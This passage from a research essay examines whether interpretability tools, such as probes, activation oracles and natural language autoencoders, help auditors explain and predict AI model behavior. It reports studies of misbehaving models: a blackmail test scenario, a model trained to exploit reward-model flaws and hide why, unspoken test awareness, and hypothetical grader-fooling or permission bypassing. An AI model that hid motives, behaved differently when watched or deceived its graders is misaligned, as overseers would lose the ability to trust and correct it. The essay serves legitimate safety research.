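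A little arithmetic shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let u be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 for an opponent's disc ("yours"). Let r be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's color, with +1 for black, is then

color = u × r

A black disc has u = +1 on Black's turns and u = −1 on White's, and a white disc has the reverse. Over a whole game, u therefore averages about zero for both colors. No weighted sum of u and r can replace their product, but a small neural network can compute it. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe was computing this product.

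Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the two sets of labels on the same model.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

They could also edit the board simply by adding the new probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

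Nanda and colleagues warn that the choice of labels risks "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. This choice also affects explanations. If Nanda is right about the nonlinear probe, it combines ownership with whose turn it is, and an attribution for its score would include that step even though the model may not have performed it. A developer training a monitor for "harmful requests" could have the same problem if the model tracks several simpler properties instead. A linear probe might then fail even though the model contains the information, while a more powerful probe might succeed by doing some of the computation itself.

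"Mine" and "yours" may not be the final description either. The linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that learns one vector per square and one per state, and combines them. This probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters, and the researchers could recover the linear directions from it. Edits made with either kind of probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. So passing the editing test shows that a probe has found something the model uses, but two different descriptions of it can both pass.

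### Many local rules

The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* objects that the model may have no single method for working out the board. The model seems instead to combine many rules, each of which covers a small area and is usually but not always right. Under one rule, if a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. The rule misfires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The report also describes neurons that respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

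In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the board. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then removed the neurons that detect when a particular line of discs makes a particular square a legal move. For squares away from the center, the move lost at least 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the positions where that line made it legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different line did. The neurons therefore have the specific role the trees describe, but other parts of the model usually keep the move's probability from falling that far.

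I don't think local rules are a strong objection to the latent saliency maps. The rules concern how the model computes the board and turns it into moves. The example rule works by updating the same board that the probe reads. A commenter on the report adds that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like many unrelated local checks if it ran in parallel.

Other evidence limits what the maps explain. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares may be legal by then, so a shortcut could be enough. Still, editing the board in the second half of games left only 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit, so the model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) allow for this in *What Does it Mean for a Neural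 Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, where they say that a decoded state that predicts a model's output only approximately should count as a partial explanation.

The board may also matter only for the task the model was trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained several kinds of network on Othello moves, then fine-tuned them on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, so they didn't generalize as if they were using the board. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

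This is consistent with the editing experiments, which measured only legal moves. A successful edit therefore supports a claim about one behavior. Even if a monitor's direction affects whether a model refuses requests, it may have no effect when the model writes code.

### Replications and a contrasting result in chess

Later studies have supported the basic finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the model's linear representation of the board affects predictions at certain layers roughly halfway through the model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) conclude that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learn the board's layout when trained on Othello.

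In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new models on games with altered rules, such as one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing color. Linear "mine" and "yours" probes worked for all of them. When a model had learned two games, using the directions from one game to edit the board in the other worked almost as well as using the other game's own directions.

Chess gave a different result. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on lists of chess moves and trained linear probes to read the board from the last layer. They then had an opponent choose legal moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. If the models relied on that board, this should have caused many illegal moves, but it sometimes caused fewer than when the model chose both sides' moves.

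For models trained on the three largest datasets, the researchers also looked at the illegal moves this opponent did cause. In 81–98% of cases, the board decoded by the probe correctly showed that the move was illegal, but the model predicted it anyway. The gradients of the probe's loss and the model's prediction loss were also almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of at most 0.034. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of these models.

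That conclusion may be too broad, because their probes read only the last layer. In Othello-GPT, edits confined to the deepest layers worked poorly, since few layers remained to turn the new board into new moves. The chess models might use a board in their middle layers and only carry a copy of it to the last layer. Editing the middle layers would test this. Until someone does, the result is good evidence about the last-layer board but weaker evidence about the models as a whole. The same uncertainty applies to a monitor that reads only a model's last layer.

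### What makes Othello easier

A developer could try a similar edit on a misuse probe by changing the activations until the probe no longer raises a flag, then comparing the model's replies. But it would be hard to know what reply to expect. A short program can list the legal moves on any edited Othello board, even one that no real game could reach, but no program can determine how a model should answer a request after someone has removed its "harmfulness". If the model stops refusing, the edit may have removed the concept the developer had in mind, or only something that accompanies it.

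The labels are also less certain. Every Othello square is black, white or empty, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that terms such as "is socially toxic" are hard to formalize and usually depend on human judgment. In Othello, the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is determine the legal moves. Nobody has a similar list of everything that could affect a chatbot's reply, so a monitor may leave out something important without anyone noticing. Nanda adds that Othello-GPT, unlike a language model, probably has more capacity than its task requires.

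Some of these difficulties appear even in Othello. Li and colleagues trained a second model on games from human championships, where players choose moves to win. Its latent saliency maps highlighted many squares besides those that made the move legal. The researchers find this reasonable because expert moves depend on the whole position. But the rules don't specify which squares should influence a good move, so the researchers had no correct answer to check these maps against.

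## Explanations of activations in words

A probe only scores a property that its developers chose in advance, so auditors also want a more general way to read activations. One approach is to have a second language model describe an activation in English. An auditor who receives a flag could run this *describer* on the activation at the flagged token and read a sentence about what the base model was representing there.

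The describer adds a third branch to the fork between the monitor and the model's upper layers:

z = D(h(x))

Here D is the describer and z is the sentence it writes about the activation h(x). The formula contains neither the probe's weights w nor the upper layers g, so z does not explain the flag or the reply, even if it mentions both. D is also a large language model, and its own knowledge and tendencies can end up in the sentence.

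### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a describer that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the base model to accept activations as well as text. The prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own vector u at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

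u′ = u + ‖u‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracles trained on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks of giving the words just before or after the activation.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle wasn't trained on activations from these versions, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. That is still low, but the oracle can't have copied the word from the prompt, which didn't contain it.

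Other successes are harder to interpret. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that many of them come from *text inversion*, where the oracle recovers the nearby text from the activation and answers from that. An oracle can also answer from its own weights without using the activation. On three tasks where text inversion couldn't help, oracles did at best slightly better than chance. When asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem the base model was about to solve, the oracle kept giving the same few numbers, whatever the problem was.

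### A round trip through English

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a describer that doesn't need questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the base model together. The *verbalizer*, V, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes four or five short snippets about it. The *reconstructor*, R, is cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the snippets and tries to produce the original activation. The pair is a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, and its loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

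L = E‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(h)

The researchers report this as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The loss doesn't require these descriptions to be readable English, and the verbalizer writes nonsense without preparation.

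The researchers therefore start by fine-tuning both copies on text summaries. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" there. Claude guesses without seeing any activations. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's guess from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Joint training then raises it to 0.6–0.8, with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style.

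### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true sentences

Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalized" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every reconstruction would be the same as before, although the sentences about rewards would now be wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this for any consistent relabeling π:

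R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z)

The relabeling doesn't change the score, so even the highest score doesn't guarantee that a person who takes the sentences literally will learn the truth.

The initial summaries and the penalty make such a complete swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the explanations' ordinary meaning.

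But a reconstructor can rely on an explanation's general meaning and ignore the details. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims clearly affected the reconstruction. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Still, training does little to make a claim accurate if the claim has no effect on the score.

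*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more drastic experiment on the same Qwen model. The researchers asked Claude for deliberately false summaries and started training from them. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from normal summaries. A judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. Both percentages are very low, partly because the model and training set were small.

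One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and those words are very useful for reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It got an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for one of their NLAs. A verbalizer could therefore get most of that score by quoting the end of the passage.

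Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying an activation from explaining what it does. They imagine an explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The claim about words may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the claim about the model's decision, which is the one an auditor wants, could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

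### When the describer already knows the answer

A describer can also produce a true sentence that doesn't come from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two methods older than NLAs. *Patchscopes* inserts one activation into a copy of the model with no further training. *LIT* fine-tunes the copy to answer questions and gives it the activations from every token. The researchers compared both methods with the same model reading the original text without activations.

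The test questions were common ones, such as which currency a country mentioned in the text uses. The table gives average accuracy across six kinds of question.

| Method | What the answering model receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations from every token | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary prompting | The text | 64% | 68% |

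The activations gave no overall advantage. A separate model could also reconstruct the text from the activations, and answering from the reconstructed text worked as well as LIT on most question types. These tests therefore can't show whether a describer reports anything about the base model beyond the text that model read.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people and trained the base model, but not the describer, on their biographies. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted their name. A second version shuffled these facts among the people, and a third used made-up names and attributes.

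| Facts the base model learned | LIT | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the person's name | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only when it could guess the country from the name. When given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the describer gave answers that matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

The researchers then trained the describer on a larger set of made-up facts. LIT's accuracy averaged 24% over the six attributes when both the base model and the describer had learned the facts, and 27% when only the describer had. If the describer's answers reflected the base model's knowledge, accuracy should have been close to chance in the second case, but it was no lower than in the first.

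The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the base model may not have retrieved a person's favorite food at the layers the researchers read, and a describer can't recover a fact that isn't in the activation. In the larger dataset, a linear probe on the activations was right only 18–38% of the time, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. But missing information doesn't explain why the describer answered from its own associations instead of giving no answer.

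The secret-word result shows that describers aren't limited to what they already know. Bazzani and Mossing's tests on Qwen3-8B are an intermediate case. They asked Qwen to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could use. The explanations apparently expressed information that was in Qwen's activations but that Qwen couldn't state when asked.

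### Checks on individual explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to check their most interesting findings. In one of these findings, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had already planned its rhyme.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

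Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

Adding a large enough multiple of Δ at the line break made the model end on "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6.

This experiment involves the upper layers, because they turn the changed activation into a new rhyme. But Δ comes from text that repeatedly mentions mice, so it might just make mouse-related words more likely.

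A second edit avoids that problem. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation gave a direction that produced more odd numbers than a random direction did. But the behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup on the public version of the model. They interpret the result as evidence about the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the instructions or a tendency toward a particular answer, and that the same edit would also work in either of those cases.

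The NLA also helped researchers study a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they studied, the explanations mentioned the language the model switched to long before the switch, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

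The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. They searched the data and found such examples. The explanations were a useful lead, but the evidence for the cause came from the training data.

In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive. An auditor who read only the explanation at that token could easily have concluded that the model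 was planning to deceive.

### Confabulation

The same explanations contain many invented details. Researchers call such fluent but unfounded statements *confabulations*. In the couplet example, the NLA's explanation included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the explanation included the name of a source that the text didn't mention.

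For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. They recommend reading explanations for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim if it recurs at several neighboring tokens. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge a single claim.

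Denamganaï's experiments support the preference for themes over details. A language model judge tried to pick the true account of a conversation from among versions with one or two details changed. With the NLA's explanation as evidence, the judge closed 12% of the gap between uninformed and perfect ranking for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it closed 92–100%. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation an account described than for checking its details.

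Themes are more accurate partly because vague claims are harder to get wrong. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mostly because the explanations became vaguer and more hedged. Rewarding accuracy only briefly at the end of training worked better.

Ten similar explanations also aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because neighboring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer explains all of them. A theme that the verbalizer tends to produce regardless of the activation would recur just as a real theme would.

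These rules also come from claims that researchers could check against the text. It isn't known whether they work as well for claims that can't be checked that way, such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader".

### Unspoken suspicions of a test

Developers test models in staged scenarios, and a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and the NLA paper concludes that its method can also detect suspicions they don't write down. In one transcript of a scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model didn't mention a test, but an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

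Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found signs of it in any of the 50 explanations.

If the 50 explanations were independent, a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test in each would be enough to produce a figure of 26%, since 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ is about 26%. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the explanations mention a test. The researchers warn that the measure is useful only for comparisons, and that the choice to count any one token out of 50 is arbitrary.

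They made three changes that should affect how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. The measure shifted as they expected each time, but each shift could have another explanation.

| Change | Effect on mentions of testing | Explanation that doesn't require a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Use evaluations instead of real conversations | Usually more mentions | Many evaluations have a recognizable format |
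| Steer toward or away from the idea of a test | More or fewer mentions, respectively | The verbalizer reads the added direction |
| Rewrite prompts to be more realistic | Equal or fewer mentions on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise | The rewriting removes the recognizable format |

Šekrst and Geld make this objection in general terms. The results show that the activations differ between tests and real use, but a representation of artificial-sounding prompts would respond to the same changes.

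The verbalizer is a version of Claude and may have learned what SWE-bench problems look like, so it could recognize the format from the activation and mention the benchmark even if the base model had not made that connection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the verbalizer receives only one activation, but they describe this as speculation. Two Claude Code transcripts of real work also counted as aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, and the explanations reflected that topic.

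There is no record of the model's belief to check these explanations against. Asking the model afterwards lets it make new inferences, and its answer may not be honest. What the model writes isn't a reliable standard either. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because the 50-token sample often missed the relevant passage.

To create a case with a known answer, researchers could train a base model to treat an arbitrary marker, such as a row of asterisks, as the sign of a test, then explain its activations with a verbalizer made before that training. If the explanations mentioned testing when the marker appeared, the connection must have come from the activation, because the verbalizer couldn't have supplied it from its own training. This wouldn't show that the model believed it was in a test in any richer sense.

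### Three sources of a sentence

Suppose an explanation reads "the user is a native Russian speaker", and the user's message mentions vodka. The base model may have inferred this and represented it in the activation. Or the activation may contain only the word "vodka" from the visible text, and the describer may have added the link to Russia from its own knowledge. The explanation is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to change one source at a time to find out which one the claim came from.

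| Possible source | Check | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| The visible text | Give the text, without the activation, to another model | That model makes the same claim |
| The describer's knowledge | Use a describer with different training on the same activation | The claim changes with the describer |
| The base model's activation | Run another version of the base model on the same text, with the same describer | The claim changes with the base model |

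The first check is the easiest and should be done before the others. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows why it matters even for labels that researchers compute directly from a model's activations. Simple classifiers given only the embeddings of the input words predicted these labels about as well as the model itself did, or better. In earlier studies, the model's ability to predict them had looked like a form of introspection.

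If a text-only model produces the same claim, the explanation is no longer evidence that the base model represented it. The base model could still have represented the user as Russian, since a person reading the message might also guess this.

The third check gives the most direct evidence. In the language-switching case, Anthropic could run the same NLA on versions of Opus trained with and without the faulty examples. If "Russian" appeared only for the version trained on them, the difference would have to come from that version's activations, because the text and the describer would be the same. An edit like the one from "rabbit" to "mouse" could then test whether that part of the activation affects the language of the reply.

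## Whether these explanations help auditors predict behavior

A good explanation of a model's behavior should help a reader predict what the model will do when the input changes, a property called *counterfactual simulatability*. In the invented moderation report, the highlighted slur helps a reader predict how deleting it would affect the flag, but is little help in predicting how the deletion would affect the model's next word.

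Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation adds to what a predictor could work out without it:

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A is the share of changed inputs for which the predictor correctly guesses the model's answer. If A rises from 80% to 86% when the predictor sees the explanation, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.3, so the predictor makes 30% fewer errors.

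Researchers tested explanations that models wrote of their own answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The explanations helped predict the behavior of all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoids taking active measures. Contrary to that explanation, it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

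So explanations can pass this kind of test, at least on short, structured questions. The explanations in that study came from the model's ordinary output, not from its activations.

### Odd behaviors with tested causes

To test tools that read activations, researchers need many behaviors whose causes someone has checked. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that collects them. CHIVE starts with thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviors that occur at least 30% of the time. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. CHIVE samples 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and another model counts how many show the behavior.

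One behavior was a mistake Google's Gemma-3-27B made when explaining a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave 9 as the highest possible number.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
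| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment on what the parameters do | 73% |

The names evidently caused Gemma's error, and the rest of the script made little difference. This explains only Gemma's behavior, since the edits don't show which internal computations the names affected.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded cases in between. These margins matter because a rate estimated from 30 responses is imprecise. When both rates are near 50%, the difference between them has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance alone would very rarely produce a change of 50 points.

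The false claims are hard to dismiss because each one names a cause that the investigating model had selected for testing. The researchers also filtered out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they couldn't reproduce. That left 1,294 claims about Gemma, of which 682 were true.

### Three tools and no improvement

For each claim, a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder. Each call to the NLA or the sparse autoencoder covered up to 32 chosen tokens. For each token, the sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features and their labels.

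The researchers didn't let the predictor edit the prompt or the activations, because then it could have run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result.

| AUROC by predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
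| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, both with and without written reasoning, and for the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight. Several of the researchers had helped to develop activation oracles or NLAs, so they had little reason to want a negative result.

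The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The NLA changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four-fifths of these changes were toward "no effect". As a result, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Overall accuracy was about two points lower than with the transcript alone. A predictor that became more skeptical of every claim would show much the same pattern, so the improvement on false claims isn't good evidence that the NLA provided useful information about them.

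The explanations improved some individual predictions and worsened others. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations", and Opus had to predict whether Gemma would make the same error without the surrounding program. The NLA's descriptions repeated that phrase and didn't mention the surrounding program. After reading them, Opus raised its estimate that the error would persist, and it did.

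In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that Gemma would look up the same channel even if the default were changed. When Opus had only the transcript, it leaned toward the correct prediction.

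### Cause and behavior without the link

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. For 479 true claims, a language model judge looked for such a statement in the NLA descriptions that Opus had requested and found one for only three (0.6%). Checking every token of the transcripts raised this only to 1.2%, so a poor choice of tokens wasn't the main problem.

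The judge found at least one weaker hint for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If true and false claims are equally likely beforehand, finding a hint raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 0.47/(0.47 + 0.30), or about 61%. But the hints added little to what the transcript already showed, since including them in the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

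The three tools may miss the link between the parameter names and the wrong range because the model computes it in its upper layers, which none of the tools runs. Karvonen and colleagues consider this explanation but leave open the possibility that the activations contain the link and better tools could extract it.

The highest achievable score on the test is also unknown, because some of these results may be impossible to predict without running the edit. But comparing a predictor's scores with and without a tool doesn't require a perfect score.

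### How real audits differ

Auditors can answer that question by renaming the parameters, sampling from Gemma and counting the errors, so they don't need an activation reader for it. They mostly want these tools for questions they can't settle this way. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about CHIVE, one of the researchers gives the example of a model that avoids seriously harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested. Checking this would take a more realistic test, and a convincing scenario in which a model could kill a person is very hard to build. Another example is an answer with a flaw that the model has detected but that is too subtle for people to notice.

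In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations. Auditors also often report what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behavior, and they can focus on unusually specific or surprising tool outputs.

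These are fair reasons not to apply the result to every use of the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work. Claims about what a model believes also often depend on a prediction. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model bypassed a permission check because it thought the bypass was legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it thought the bypass was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" for now. They also note that most of the case studies in Anthropic's system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

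### A model with a planted motive

Some of the same tools have done better in *auditing games*, where an investigator tries to uncover something researchers deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with four teams of human researchers. For the NLA paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted the game for an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 mistaken preferences of *reward models* (the models that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, the auditor had to report that the target was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models, not just that it put chocolate in recipes.

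Anthropic reports that when auditors had no access to the target's training data, those with an NLA won 12–15% of the time and those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for something like a recipe, got a reply that included chocolate, and ran the NLA on that reply. Some of the NLA's descriptions labeled the chocolate as an instance of "known reward model biases".

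That is a large relative improvement, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect a behavior to the motive, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors they found. It also worked only at a suitable layer. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases, but not the general idea of exploiting reward models.

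An auditor with access to the right data may not need the NLA. The NLA provided no benefit when the auditor could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional documents. The auditor often searched for "reward model" and found those documents almost immediately.

The NLA's mentions of reward models could come from the describer's own knowledge rather than the target's activations. The NLA's own training text didn't include the fictional documents, but both halves of the NLA started as copies of the target, which had been trained on them. The wins are still valid, because the motive was real and the reports identified it. Repeating the game with an NLA built from a version of Haiku that had never been trained on the documents would help to show whether the activations contained this information.

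The grading may also have favored the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier version of the grader gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule to give such evidence credit. They checked the new version against their own judgments of 22 reports. Under this rule, an auditor could succeed by quoting NLA descriptions that labeled the behavior correctly, without testing whether the motive caused the behavior.

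### Suggesting a cause and confirming one

The two results are compatible because the auditor had a different job in each. In the game, it didn't know what to look for, and a description that mentioned reward models gave it an idea that nothing in a recipe would suggest. If an idea was wrong, the auditor lost only some time. In CHIVE, the claim already specified a possible cause and a behavior, so a tool that mentioned both added little. The predictor needed to know whether one caused the other, and a misleading description could make it change a right answer to a wrong one.

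Planted motives may also be unusually easy to spot. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject biases its activations enough for simple tools to reveal the subject. An auditor can then look for anything that seems out of place in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt that would not seem out of place, such as a parameter name.

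Even a tool for suggesting causes should do better than guesses made without it. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviors from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes that the NLA had helped to find. For each behavior, they asked each model ten times for five guesses at the cause. For every behavior, at least 60% of the attempts included the published cause among the first three guesses. For the model that answered English messages in Russian, Opus 4.1 listed the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three.

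The comparison somewhat favors guessing, because the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have included the details that mattered. Guessing also produces three ideas without showing which one to pursue. Still, the comparison weakens the case that the NLA was necessary for those discoveries. The planted motive is a better example of a hypothesis that was hard to reach without an NLA, since auditors with other tools rarely found it.

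### People who read highlights

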